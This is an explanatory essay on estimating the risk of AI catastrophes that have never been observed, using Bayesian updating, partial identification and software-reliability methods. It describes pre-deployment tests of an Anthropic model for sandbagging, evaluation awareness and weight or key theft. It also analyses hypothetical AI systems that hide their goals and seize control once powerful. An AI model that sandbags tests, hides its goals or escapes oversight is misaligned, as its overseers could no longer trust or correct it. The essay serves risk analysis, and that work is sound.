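# Estimating the risk of AI catastrophes that cannot be observed in advance

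## Why some AI failures cannot be counted before they matter

Risk analysts usually base their first estimate of an accident's probability on how often such accidents have happened. Insurers count car crashes, and aviation authorities count engine failures. This method does not work for catastrophes caused by artificial intelligence (AI), because none has happened yet. For some of the failures that worry researchers most, such as a system permanently escaping human control, the first case would come too late to learn from. Any estimate of an AI catastrophe's probability therefore depends on indirect evidence and on what the person making the estimate believed before seeing that evidence.

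Developers face this problem whenever they decide how much power to give a new model. In early 2026, the AI company Anthropic had to decide whether to let its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, work as an agent inside the company's own systems, running commands and changing code with little supervision. Anthropic had allowed internal use of earlier models as soon as a version looked ready based on checks during training. This time, according to the model's system card (the developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests), it held the model back for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen quick assessments. The team replayed a week of real coding requests, checked whether the model deliberately underperformed on tests of dangerous abilities, and tried to get it to steal cryptographic keys or its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They found no evidence of coherent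 misaligned goals, meaning goals that the model pursues consistently and its developers never intended, and recommended going ahead.

The 24 hours of testing missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only later, in monitored internal use. There the company observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all of them with earlier versions of the model. According to Anthropic, many of the worst behaviours are rare, so testers need a great many transcripts to see one. It also says that the automated auditor had trouble simulating very long working sessions, that a small test group could not reproduce the variety of a whole company's work, and that testers focused on blatant failures because they had only one day. Because the company could recover from these incidents, it could learn from them, and it adjusted the model's training several times. If one of them had been irreversible,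 the company could have learned just as much, but the lesson would have been much less useful because the harm could not be undone.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) called the overall risk from the model it assessed very low, though higher than for its predecessors. By August the company had raised its rating of catastrophic harm from misalignment to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. No AI catastrophe had occurred by either date, so the company could not have based the change on a count of them. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company has since been testing a longer wait, of 14 days, between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to improve later models.

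### Three reasons the data come late

Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". A developer wants an AI system to behave safely in situations where it could do catastrophic harm, but can train and test it only in situations where it could not. This difficulty includes several obstacles, and it helps to consider them separately because a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

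The harm from an AI failure may be irreversible. An airliner crash is a disaster for the people aboard, but it leaves behind the airline industry, other aircraft of the same type, and investigators who can find the cause in the wreckage and add the crash to the statistics. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, notes that aviation can aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, whereas work on alignment (getting AI systems to act compatibly with human values) lacks the base-rate data and well-defined failure modes that would make such a figure meaningful. It would also be unethical to test a system until it fails when the failure might harm a whole civilisation.

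*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a claim of irreversible loss needs to explain why the realistic routes to recovery would stay closed, because a failure to recover by some chosen date does not establish permanence. Anthropic's April update sorted its concerns partly by whether the damage could be reversed. If a model tampered with a few important safety experiments, staff could reverse most of the damage if they caught it reasonably quickly. Other scenarios involved unrecoverable actions, for which reviewing a model's work afterwards is the wrong kind of monitoring.

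Writers on AI safety often describe the irreversible case as a "first critical try". In the version that *Do we have a plan for the “first critical try” problem?* restates, alignment has to work the first time a system operates at a dangerous level of intelligence, because a failure then kills everyone. Such a moment may not be inevitable. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith ties it to the first point, if there is one, at which AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. He adds that getting through it would not end the danger, since each later move into a new kind of dangerous situation is another critical try. It would, however, provide some evidence that the approach works.

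Data can also be missing because the failure needs a level of ability or access that no system has yet had. A developer might want to know how an AI system would behave if it were far more intelligent, or in a world where someone had cured cancer. Such a test might be safe, but nobody can run it yet. Fewer tests are safe as ability grows. On Carlsmith's account, a superintelligence with sufficient hacking skill might be dangerous to run at all under most available computer security. Test pilots push a prototype a little faster on each flight, and drug trials begin with small doses. The thing under test stays the same from one step to the next, so mild trouble at a low setting gives warning of worse at a high one. Each new AI model is a different system, so tests of earlier models give less reliable warning. Anthropic did draw on its experience with earlier models, which had shown no sign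 of coherent hidden goals, but gave it less weight than before because the jump in ability from the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was larger than the jumps between earlier releases.

Finally, testing may miss the failure. Anthropic described three possibilities compatible with its clean assessment of Mythos Preview: the model had no unknown dangerous tendencies, it had some and concealed them, or it had some that the tests did not draw out often or legibly enough for anyone to notice. The company thought the first significantly more likely, and thought concealment unlikely because the model seemed too poor at keeping secrets. There was also some sign that the model could tell tests from ordinary work. In about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural test suite, Anthropic found internal evidence of the model considering that it might be under test, which researchers call evaluation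 awareness. Anthropic judged this rate low enough that, together with its other evidence, it still had a reasonably comprehensive picture.

A fatigue crack in a wing grows at the same rate whether or not an inspector is looking at it. Medicines do have something like a failure that tests never reveal, since a trial of a few thousand people will usually miss a side effect that strikes one patient in fifty thousand. But once the drug is on sale, doctors report the cases one by one, so the side effect is counted late but still in time for the regulator to change the label or withdraw the product.

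### Prior, likelihood ratio and posterior

Bayes' theorem gives the amount by which a clean test result should change an assessor's estimate of risk. Suppose an assessor thinks, before any testing, that a new model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous tendency. This starting probability is the *prior*. Suppose also that the test flags 80% of models with the tendency and none without it, and that the new model passes.

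Under the assessor's prior, 100 out of 1,000 such models have the dangerous tendency and 900 do not. The test catches 80 of the 100, so 920 models pass, including 20 that have the tendency. The probability that a passing model has the tendency is therefore 20 out of 920, or about 2.2%. This is the *posterior*, the probability after taking the test result into account.

The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. A bad model passes 20% of the time and a sound one always passes, so the ratio for a pass is 0.2. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the posterior odds. Here, odds of 1 to 9 that the model is bad become 1 to 45, which is the same 2.2%.

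If the tendency is well hidden and the test catches only 10% of bad models, a bad model is nearly as likely to pass as a sound one. The likelihood ratio is 0.9, so a pass lowers the 10% prior only to about 9%.

| Prior | Posterior after a pass, if the test catches 80% of bad models | Posterior after a pass, if it catches 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 16.7% | 47.4% |

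Each column shows three people who agree entirely about the test but still end up far apart, because they started far apart. With many good, independent tests, they would converge (statisticians say that their priors wash out). Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) observe in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* that the exact prior matters little in most scientific work because evidence keeps coming in, but that it becomes disproportionately important where evidence is sparse.

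### Randomness and ignorance

A probability of 10% can reflect either randomness or ignorance. Lohn (2026) illustrates the difference with a die in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*. ("P(doom)" is common shorthand for the probability of an AI apocalypse.) You have seen three of the die's six faces, one with a star and two blank, but not the other three. How the die will land is random, which specialists call aleatoric uncertainty. You also don't know what is on the hidden faces. This is epistemic uncertainty, and a better theory of how dice tumble won't reduce it.

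Lohn then asks about the star in three ways and gets three different answers. One of the six faces is known to have a star, so the support for a star is 1/6. Two faces are known to lack one, so a star remains possible on the other four, and its plausibility is 4/6. If asked for a plain probability, you might answer 1/3, because a third of the faces you have seen have stars. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 reflects what you don't know about the hidden faces, and it would close if you turned them over.

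The answer of 1/3 relies on an implicit prior that hidden faces have stars at the same rate as visible ones. Someone who thought each hidden face was as likely as not to have a star would compute 1/6 + (3/6 × 1/2) and answer 5/12. The three visible faces can't settle which answer is right. Rolling the die a few hundred times would, but repeated rolls are impossible when a catastrophe ends the game.

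Lohn thinks ignorance dominates in AI risk, unlike in computer intrusions, which happen often enough for statistics. One study found that AI models recommended tactical nuclear strikes in 95% of simulated crises. That figure is a frequency within the simulation, but experts still don't know how real crises will unfold or how far leaders will defer to an AI system's advice. Lohn concludes that analysts should report evidence for and against a catastrophe separately, but concedes that experts may be no better at supplying those figures than at supplying probabilities. A Bayesian would keep the single probability and express the ignorance as sensitivity to the prior, as in the example of the hidden faces.

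The comparison to a die misleads in one respect, because a die's odds are fixed and the risk from AI can change. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that developing AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the risk depends on how carefully developers train their systems and whether they hold them back when something looks wrong. He has an obvious interest in this being true, but the point holds regardless, because any estimate of AI risk depends on an assumption about what people will do, and people who act on the estimate may change the risk. Beard and colleagues handle this mostly by assuming that people will keep reducing risk about as much as they did when the estimate was made.

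### What "unprecedented" means

An unprecedented event is one with no case on record. It may be likely or unlikely, and its probability may be easy or hard to estimate. Nobody has witnessed the impact of an asteroid ten kilometres across, but astronomers can usefully estimate the chance of one. They can survey the asteroids that cross the Earth's orbit, date old craters, and calculate paths using mechanics that they have checked on many other bodies and that will be the same next century.

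Beard and colleagues describe other ways to estimate the risk of an event that has never happened. Analysts can fit a curve to smaller events of the same kind and extend it to sizes not yet seen, as some have done for deaths from biological attacks. They can treat the catastrophe as the last link in a chain of events that have each happened separately, and multiply the conditional probabilities. They can also study near misses. Each method requires an assumption about how past events relate to the catastrophe, for instance that large events follow the same curve as small ones.

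People also make such leaps in ordinary life, often rightly. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend Bob would not kill him given the chance, though Bob has never had the chance, and the engineers of the moon landing got a very complicated task right on the first try that mattered. He adds that an AI system only needs to be safe in the situations it will actually face, not in every conceivable dangerous one. But confidence in Bob rests on long experience with him and with people generally, and the moon landing relied on physics that engineers could test piece by piece. It is harder to say what could support similar confidence in a new AI model.

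Researchers can use six kinds of evidence in place of the missing cases. Theory about how AI systems acquire goals gives reasons for a higher or lower initial estimate of the risk. A record of operation without failures puts some limit on how frequent failures can be. Accident models break a disaster into a chain of smaller events whose rates people can measure. Nuclear engineers have developed these models furthest, and biosecurity researchers have tried something similar for pandemics that have not happened. Near misses show how far along such a chain events have already gone. Expert forecasts summarise scattered knowledge as a number. Tests on AI systems let researchers observe behaviour directly, though only under test conditions. Developers increasingly combine several of these kinds of evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

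## When evidence overrides a starting belief and when it cannot

Two theorems describe when evidence makes priors wash out, and their conditions help explain why this may not happen for AI catastrophes.

### Two theorems about agreement

In 1962 Blackwell and Dubins considered two people who watch the same endless stream of observations and update their beliefs by Bayes' theorem. They proved that the two people's forecasts of everything still to come will merge, as long as neither gives zero probability to something the other thinks possible. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, describe this condition as agreement on which events are possible. The two people can at first disagree by any amount about how likely those events are.

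An online economics lecture, QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, simulates the process with a biased coin that lands heads 65% of the time. A sceptic starts by expecting heads about 11% of the time, and an optimist about 89%. After 600 flips, their forecasts for the next flip differ by only about one percentage point. If one person is instead certain that the rate is 30% and the other that it is 75%, no number of flips will change either belief.

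Strictly, a coin with a fixed bias falls under the other theorem, the Bernstein-von Mises theorem, which concerns estimates of a fixed quantity. *A deterministic and computable Bernstein-von Mises theorem* (2019) traces the idea back to Laplace. As data accumulate, the posterior approaches a narrow bell curve whose position depends less and less on the prior. The prior must give some probability to every neighbourhood of the true value. The version in *Bayesian nonparametric statistics, St-Flour lecture notes* (2024) also has an explicit testing condition, which requires, roughly, that the true value can be distinguished from the alternatives with enough data.

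Agreement can also take a long time. QuantEcon simulated 80 more coins, with biases drawn from the sceptic's prior, and measured the gap between the two people's beliefs on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After 2,000 flips, the gap was still 0.30 or more for about a third of the coins. Agreement was slowest for coins that land heads less than 0.4% of the time, because the optimist had given almost no weight to such low rates and needed many flips to accept one.

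Nielsen and Stewart point out in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that Blackwell and Dubins also assume the evidence will eventually settle every question at issue. This assumption gives little comfort when the question is whether a catastrophe will happen. Suppose one hypothesis is that AI systems will behave well until 2040 and then seize control, and another is that they will behave well forever. Both hypotheses predict the same observations until 2040. As the theorem implies, their supporters will come to agree, but only once the catastrophe has happened or failed to happen.

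### Why ten passes may be worth no more than one

A test of an AI model can have the same weakness on a smaller scale. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden flaw, and that a model without the flaw always passes the test while a flawed one passes 95% of the time. Out of 1,000 such models, 995 would pass, including 95 flawed ones, so a single pass lowers the probability of a flaw only from 10% to about 9.5%.

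If ten runs are independent, each has a 5% chance of exposing a flawed model, whatever the earlier results. A flawed model then has about a 60% chance of passing all ten (0.95^10). If the model does pass them all, the posterior probability that it is flawed falls to about 6.2%.

But the same 95% pass rate could arise because the test always exposes 5% of flawed models and never exposes the rest. In that case, any model that passes once will pass every time, so the nine extra runs add no information and the posterior stays at 9.5%. Ten slightly reworded versions of one scenario could come close to this. A single run of a test that catches 90% of flawed models would lower the posterior to about 1.1%. The assessor would need 45 independent passes on the weaker test to reach the same posterior.

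| Evidence | Posterior from a 10% prior | Posterior from a 0.1% prior |
|---|---|---|
| One pass on a test that catches 5% of flawed models | 9.5% | 0.095% |
| Ten independent passes on that test | 6.2% | 0.060% |
| Ten fully correlated passes on that test | 9.5% | 0.095% |
| One pass on a test that catches 90% of flawed models | 1.1% | 0.010% |

Someone who starts at 10% would need 92 independent passes on the weak test to reach 0.1%, where the second person began. The first person's odds are 111 times the second's both before testing and after any number of passes, because each pass multiplies both people's odds by the same likelihood ratio. This gap hardly matters when the evidence of safety is strong, because both probabilities become tiny. If the model fails once, both people become certain that it is flawed, because a safe model never fails. But when all the evidence consists of passes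 on a weak test, each person's final probability depends mostly on their starting one.

Real tests probably fall somewhere between full independence and full correlation. Suppose half of all flaws show up in 10% of runs and the other half never show up. A flawed model then has a 95% chance of passing a single run. Ten passes lower the 10% prior to 7.0%, but further passes can never lower it below 5.3%. They can rule out the flaws that the test can expose, but a model with a flaw that never shows up will pass every run, as a safe model would.

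### What unlimited data leave open

Econometricians call a quantity *partially identified* when even unlimited data of the available kind would narrow it only to a range. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) gives the example of Illinois, which had tested about 0.5% of its population by 6 April 2020. The results provided no direct information about the other 99.5%, so without further assumptions the infection rate could have been almost anything between 0 and 100%.

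Manski and Molinari then assumed that untested people were no more likely to have the virus than tested people. This was reasonable because people generally needed symptoms or contact with a known case to get a test. They also assumed that between 10% and 40% of people who tested negative were infected. With the data, these assumptions put the infection rate between 0.1% and 51.7%. This range is still very wide, but it depends only on assumptions that readers can inspect and dispute.

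A Bayesian can always get a single number by adding a prior. But Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, showed that the data will still be uninformative about some quantities, and for those the posterior is identical to the prior.

*Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models* (Giacomini and Kitagawa, 2020) divides the prior into two parts. Data can revise the part about what is observable, such as how often a model visibly fails a test, but not the part about what lies behind those observations, such as what share of flaws the test could never expose. In the example above, an endless series of passes would leave the assessor with a posterior between 0, if the test eventually exposes every flaw, and the original prior of 10%, if it exposes none.

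Giacomini and Kitagawa recommend reporting the lowest and highest posterior probabilities across every choice of the part of the prior that data cannot revise, because a single prior can give a false impression of precision. Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, show that with large samples, the range a Bayesian considers most probable leaves out some values that the data have not excluded. They advise researchers to also report the full range that the data allow, with information about the prior that produced the narrower one.

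### The argument for "non-canonical" probabilities

The 2026 essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* applies partial identification to AI risk. It calls a probability "canonical" if all reasonable scientific frameworks would reach roughly the same figure from the available evidence. The probability of an extinction-level asteroid impact is canonical because routine observations of orbits bear directly on it. The essay argues that the probability of an AI catastrophe is not canonical, even for an ideal Bayesian with unlimited computing power.

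The argument starts from a common way of choosing priors, which gives more weight to simpler theories. In the mathematical version, each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its prior probability. But a theory's length depends on the language used to write it. Two imaginary languages illustrate this. One is built around the ideas of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who sees disaster from misaligned AI as the default outcome. The other is built around the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison of building advanced AI to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Neither is meant to capture the man's full position. A story in which an AI system deceives its developers and takes over might be short in the first language and long in the second. A story in which institutions keep AI under control might be the reverse.

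According to the author, both kinds of theory fit the history of AI so far equally well, so the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1 and another year without a catastrophe barely changes anyone's mind. The author calls this *evidential screening*.

Averaging over many theories may not help either. Suppose high-risk theories give an 80% chance of catastrophe and low-risk theories give 5%. If one language favours high-risk theories by one bit, or 2 to 1, and another favours low-risk theories by the same amount, the two averages are 55% and 30%. With a ten-bit preference, or 1,024 to 1, the averages are 79.9% and 5.1%, almost as far apart as the theories themselves. The difference in priors can't exceed the number of bits needed to translate one language into the other, so the author doesn't conclude that any number is as good as any other.

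New evidence could even push the two camps further apart. Suppose a company's new model finds many zero-day exploits, which are attacks that use software flaws the makers don't know about. One camp thinks this shows AI abilities growing faster than people's ability to control them, and raises its estimate of the risk. The other expects the scare to prompt regulation while there is still time, and lowers its estimate. If both camps start at 20%, and the first thinks the discovery is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, its estimate rises to 33%. If the second thinks the discovery is half as likely in such a world, its estimate falls to 11%.

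Nielsen and Stewart prove that the same evidence can push two perfectly rational people further apart. Each moves away from the other exactly when the likelihood ratio is below 1 for the person with the lower estimate and above 1 for the person with the higher one. In one of their examples, one polling expert gives a party a 42% chance of winning an election and another gives it 58%. Both then learn which candidates won the primaries. The first expert thinks the party has picked its weaker candidate and drops to 33%, while the second thinks it has picked its stronger one and rises to 67%.

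### Which steps hold

The essay is right that people can react to the same evidence in opposite directions, but this supports a weaker conclusion than the essay draws. A fully specified theory gives an observation the same probability no matter who uses it, and the essay's own appendix relies on this fact. People can react in opposite directions only to a broad claim, such as "there will be a catastrophe", that covers many detailed theories which they weight differently. In the zero-day example, the camps disagree about whether governments will respond to a scare, which both can observe. The election experts disagree about which candidate is stronger, and later polls could help settle that too.

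The essay instead models the gap between the camps as a random walk, in which some observations widen it and others narrow it. The camps eventually agree if fewer than half of observations widen the gap, but may never agree if most do. Suppose they start ten steps apart and each observation widens or narrows the gap by one step. Agreement then takes 50 observations on average if 40% of them widen the gap, and 500 if 49% do. Such delays could matter for policy, but they grow much less sharply than the "superexponential" slowdown the essay describes. The model also assumes that the share of disputed observations stays the same, but people who learn how governments react to scares should have less to dispute next time.

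The screening argument holds when the likelihood ratio stays near 1, because the prior then decides the answer. But the essay includes no calculation of that ratio for any actual pair of theories about AI. Its claim that even a thousand years of safe AI would not outweigh the priors is true only of theories that predict no catastrophe during those years. A theory that puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% every year would give such a record a probability of about 1 in 23,000.

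Existential catastrophe often means a permanent loss of humanity's potential, which no finite stretch of history can establish. The essay also proves that, because of this, any computer program for sorting simulated futures into "doom" and "not doom" must get some of them wrong. However, the minimum error that the proof guarantees roughly halves with each bit added to the program, so for a program of 1,000 bits it is far too small to affect anyone's estimate. The actual error could be much larger, but the theorem gives no reason to think so. Forecasters can also avoid the problem by choosing an event with a deadline, such as the death of more than a tenth of humanity before 2100.

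### Can general knowledge fill the gap?

A commenter on the essay objected that people can know a great deal about an event they have never seen. In the commenter's example, intelligent aliens whose planet has never been struck by a meteor see one the size of the Moon heading towards them, and they can use physics and geology to predict what will happen. The commenter argued that evidence about AI is also plentiful, because people who disagree about AI doom base their views on claims about algorithms, economics and politics, which a patient enough reasoner could check against what is already known.

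The author replied that the aliens face a new event produced by a familiar mechanism, whereas for AI the mechanism is in dispute. More information helps only if the rival theories predict different things, and theories of doom and of safety can both fit everything seen so far. The author accepted that one framework may predict some details better than the other. But successful theories are modular, so each camp can adopt the other's better predictions and keep its own view of whether AI will lead to catastrophe.

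The reply identifies a real obstacle, but it understates how much probability a theory loses by borrowing predictions. Suppose a theory of doom predicted that AI systems would be bad at understanding human instructions, but they turn out to be good at it. Its supporters can add a clause saying that such systems understand their instructions but won't follow them once they are powerful. The revised theory fits the evidence, but it had only part of the original theory's prior probability. The rest belonged to the version that made the wrong prediction, and that share is now lost. The same applies to a theory of safety that needs a new clause each time a model misbehaves. Everyday evidence can therefore favor one camp over the other, although it may never settle the matter.

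During the pandemic, indirect knowledge helped narrow the range of possible infection rates. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, reanalysed the data that Manski and Molinari had used. He pointed out that their assumption about negative results kept the upper limit on the infection rate at 40% or higher, whatever the data showed. Stoye replaced it with an assumption from the medical literature, that the tests detected between 70% and 95% of infections among people tested. This lowered the upper limit enough to show, by mid-April 2020, that in Italy the virus was considerably deadlier than flu.

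This didn't require testing more people, but Stoye could draw on studies of the tests' accuracy, which researchers can check against patients whose infections they confirm in other ways. Researchers have no comparable set of AI systems known to be waiting for a chance to take over, so the commenter's optimism is better justified for claims about economics or politics than for claims about what a future system would do with more power.

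### Not yet discriminated, or impossible to discriminate

The essay conflates two situations. In one, the rival hypotheses predict different observations that someone could safely make, but nobody has made them yet. In the other, they predict the same observations for everything anyone could observe before the catastrophe. *Uncertain identification* makes a related point about statistical models, that data can change the odds between distinguishable models. A likelihood ratio of 1 so far is compatible with either situation, so it doesn't show that more data will never help.

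The two camps can find out which situation they are in by trying to name an observation, possible before any catastrophe, to which they give different probabilities. The essay proposes a similar remedy, in which rival camps agree in advance on *precursors*, observable events that would come before a catastrophe, and on whether each precursor should raise or lower their estimates. One suggested precursor is an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing resources on its own. Evidence of this kind would break the screening, which is in tension with the essay's claim that more data won't save us.

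People can agree on a precursor and still take a long time to agree about the risk. Suppose two people accept that a precursor has a 30% chance of happening within five years if AI is on course for catastrophe, and a 3% chance if it isn't. If it happens, the one who started at 10% moves to 53%, but the one who started at 0.1% moves only to 1%. After three independent precursors of the same strength, they would be at 99% and 50%. If the five years pass without the event, the first person falls only to 7.4%, because the event probably wouldn't have happened even if AI were on course for catastrophe.

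The hardest case is an AI system that behaves well until it has enough power to achieve its hidden goals, and whose internal workings nobody can read. Tests of its behaviour can't distinguish it from a safe system, particularly if it recognises when it is being tested. An assessor who has only those tests must rely on their starting belief, however many the system passes. Better methods could remove this limit. If researchers found a way to read a system's goals from its internal activity, and checked it on models deliberately trained to hide their goals, they would expect different readings from a safe system and a deceptive one.

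## What a record without failures shows

A developer whose AI system has completed thousands of tasks without a serious accident has some evidence that the system is safe. Statisticians call estimating a failure rate from such a record a zero-numerator problem, because the numerator of the rate, the number of failures, is zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* lists everyday cases, including a perfect surgical record and an airline that has never had a fatal crash.

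### Three ways to calculate the limit

Suppose a system fails each trial with the same unknown probability p, and the trials are independent. Its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n.

The *rule of three* gives the largest failure rate p at which n trials without a failure would not be surprising, where "surprising" means having a chance below 5%. At that limit, (1 − p)^n equals 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so p is about 3/n. After 1,000 clean trials the limit is 0.3%. This calculation doesn't need a prior, but without one it can't give the probability that the true rate is below 0.3%.

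Laplace started from a prior on which every failure rate p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n trials without a failure, Bayes' theorem multiplies that prior by (1 − p)^n, which makes high failure rates much less probable. The mean of the resulting distribution, 1/(n + 2), is the probability that the next trial will fail. After 1,000 trials without a failure, that probability is 1 in 1,002.

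Laplace's prior is a *beta distribution* whose two parameters, a and b, are both 1. In any beta distribution, a and b work roughly like the numbers of failures and successes the assessor has already seen. The average failure rate is a/(a + b) before testing and a/(a + b + n) after n clean trials.

| Method | Average before testing | After 1,000 clean trials | Clean trials needed to reach one in a million |
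|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | none | upper limit of 3 in 1,000 | about 3 million |
| Laplace (a = 1, b = 1) | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,002 | 999,998 |
| Beta, a = 1, b = 999 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 999,000 |
| Beta, a = 0.001, b = 0.999 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,001,000 | 999 |

The last two assessors start with the same average and see the same record, but their final averages differ by a factor of about 500. The one who needs only 999 trials was already 98.6% sure that the failure rate was below one in a million. That person's average was as high as 1 in 1,000 only because of a small remaining worry that the system was very bad, which 1,000 clean trials largely remove. Those trials do little to distinguish one low rate from another, because a system that fails once in 10,000 trials has a 90% chance of producing a clean record, and one that fails once in a million has a 99.9% chance.

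*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends being "candid" rather than "conservative", which means putting everything the assessor knows into the prior. This is good advice for a new medical test that resembles many older ones, but with a new AI model, people disagree about the knowledge that would have to go into the prior.

### Starting with the belief to be shown

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago with the computers that fly aircraft. The usual requirement was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. They asked whether anyone could show that a program met the requirement before it carried passengers.

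They assumed that a program fails at a constant but unknown rate per hour. They described the assessor's belief about this rate with a gamma distribution, whose settings a and b work roughly like a failures seen in b hours. If the program then runs for t0 hours without failing, the chance that it will run for at least another t hours is

((b + t0) / (b + t0 + t))^a

For an assessor with no useful prior knowledge, they treated every failure rate as equally plausible, which sets a to 1 and b to 0. The formula then simplifies to t0/(t0 + t). This equals one half when t equals t0, so a program that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of running for another year without failing. To have an even chance of a billion hours without failure, an assessor must first observe a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years.

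Littlewood and Strigini had to choose how to represent ignorance. They first considered making both a and b almost zero, so that the result would depend almost entirely on the data. That method doesn't work when the data contain no failures, because the resulting probabilities no longer add up to one.

An experienced assessor might begin with some justified confidence in the program. Littlewood and Strigini therefore calculated which priors would leave an assessor with an even chance of a million more hours without failure after a failure-free test of only 1,000 hours. One such prior has a = 0.11 and b = 837.2. But an assessor with this prior already gives the program a 45.8% chance of running for a million hours, so the test raises that belief by only about four percentage points. Another has a = 0.5 and b = 332,333, and an assessor with that prior starts at 49.9%.

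This follows from Bayes' theorem and depends little on the gamma distribution. After a clean test, the probability that the program runs for a further million hours without failing is the earlier probability that it would survive both the test and those hours, divided by the earlier probability that it would survive the test. The assessor who started at 45.8% was already 92% sure that the program would pass, and dividing by 0.92 changes little. Someone who gave the program an even chance of passing could start at 25% and finish at 50%. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that an assessor must essentially start with the belief to be shown, which holds for anyone who expected a pass but is slightly overstated in general. If the staff of an AI company are 95% sure that a model will pass its final safety test, a pass can raise their confidence in any claim about the model by at most about a twentieth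 of what it was.

### More copies and faster tests

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would have to wait to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The average wait is 1.14 million years with a single copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Testers could rarely afford the equipment for more than ten copies.

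AI developers can run many copies of a model at once, and a million copies would accumulate a billion hours in about six weeks. However, if the copies all meet similar situations, their results are correlated and the extra hours add little evidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) studied assessors who doubt that their test runs are independent. It used conservative Bayesian inference, which gives the worst result compatible with the assumptions an assessor can defend. If the assessor thinks the software may have no faults, confidence rises with each run without a failure but levels off below certainty. If the assessor does not allow for that possibility, a long record without failures can eventually lower confidence.

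In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. Other doubts then become more important, such as whether the simulation is faithful and whether the *test oracle*, the procedure that decides if each output was correct, can be trusted. If the oracle detects only one failure in ten, a million tasks with no detected failure limit the true rate to about 3 in 100,000 rather than 3 in a million. If nobody knows what share of failures the oracle detects, the clean log sets no limit on the true rate.

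Engineers have also tried to reach very low failure rates by combining several imperfect programs, just as AI developers use one model to monitor another. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, they will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli considered the case where the two programs actually fail together once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would probably include no joint failure, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the programs were independent. Knight and Leveson had already run 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict.

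Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments could not establish such low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini were less absolute, and complained in 2011 that people cited them for a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, that they had never proposed. How low a failure rate anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect. They also said that if they rewrote their paper, they would put more emphasis on how confident an assessor should be in a claimed failure rate.

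*Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) illustrates why this confidence matters. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most a one-in-10-million chance of an accident per flight, but the other 10% have a one-in-100 chance. A passenger who knows only that the model is new and certified faces a risk of up to about one in 1,000 per flight, almost all of it from the possibility that the certificate is wrong.

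A clean record can greatly reduce this kind of doubt when bad models fail often. If bad models crash once in 100 flights and the new model makes 1,000 flights without an accident, it is almost certainly not one of the bad ones, and the risk falls to about 1.5 in 10 million. If bad models crash once in 10,000 flights, the initial risk is only about one in 100,000, and 1,000 clean flights reduce it by less than a tenth. Similarly, early use of an AI system can rule out frequent failures within weeks but leave rare ones almost as probable as before.

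### The assumption that conditions stay the same

All these formulas assume that future trials will be like past ones. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program's reliability depends on the environment it runs in, noting that operating systems failed at very different rates at different sites. Butler and Finelli assumed a constant chance of failure per input and noted that testing would take even longer if it varied.

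Giving an AI system more access breaks this assumption. Suppose a system completes a million tasks without causing serious harm, but only 200 of those tasks gave it any opportunity to do so. For tasks like the past ones, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in a million on the rate of serious harm. For tasks that offer an opportunity, only the 200 count as trials, so the limit is 1.5%. If the company then gives the system permissions that create an opportunity in every task, the upper limit for its future tasks becomes 5,000 times higher, even though the system has still caused no serious harm. If none of the million tasks offered an opportunity, n is zero and Laplace's formula gives one half, which is the average of his prior.

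An increase in ability has a similar effect even if access stays the same. A model that can't find a flaw in its company's security won't exploit one, whatever its tendencies. Its clean record reflects both its tendencies and its limitations, and the next model may lack those limitations. The old model's record is still evidence about the new one if both have similar tendencies, but that similarity needs its own evidence.

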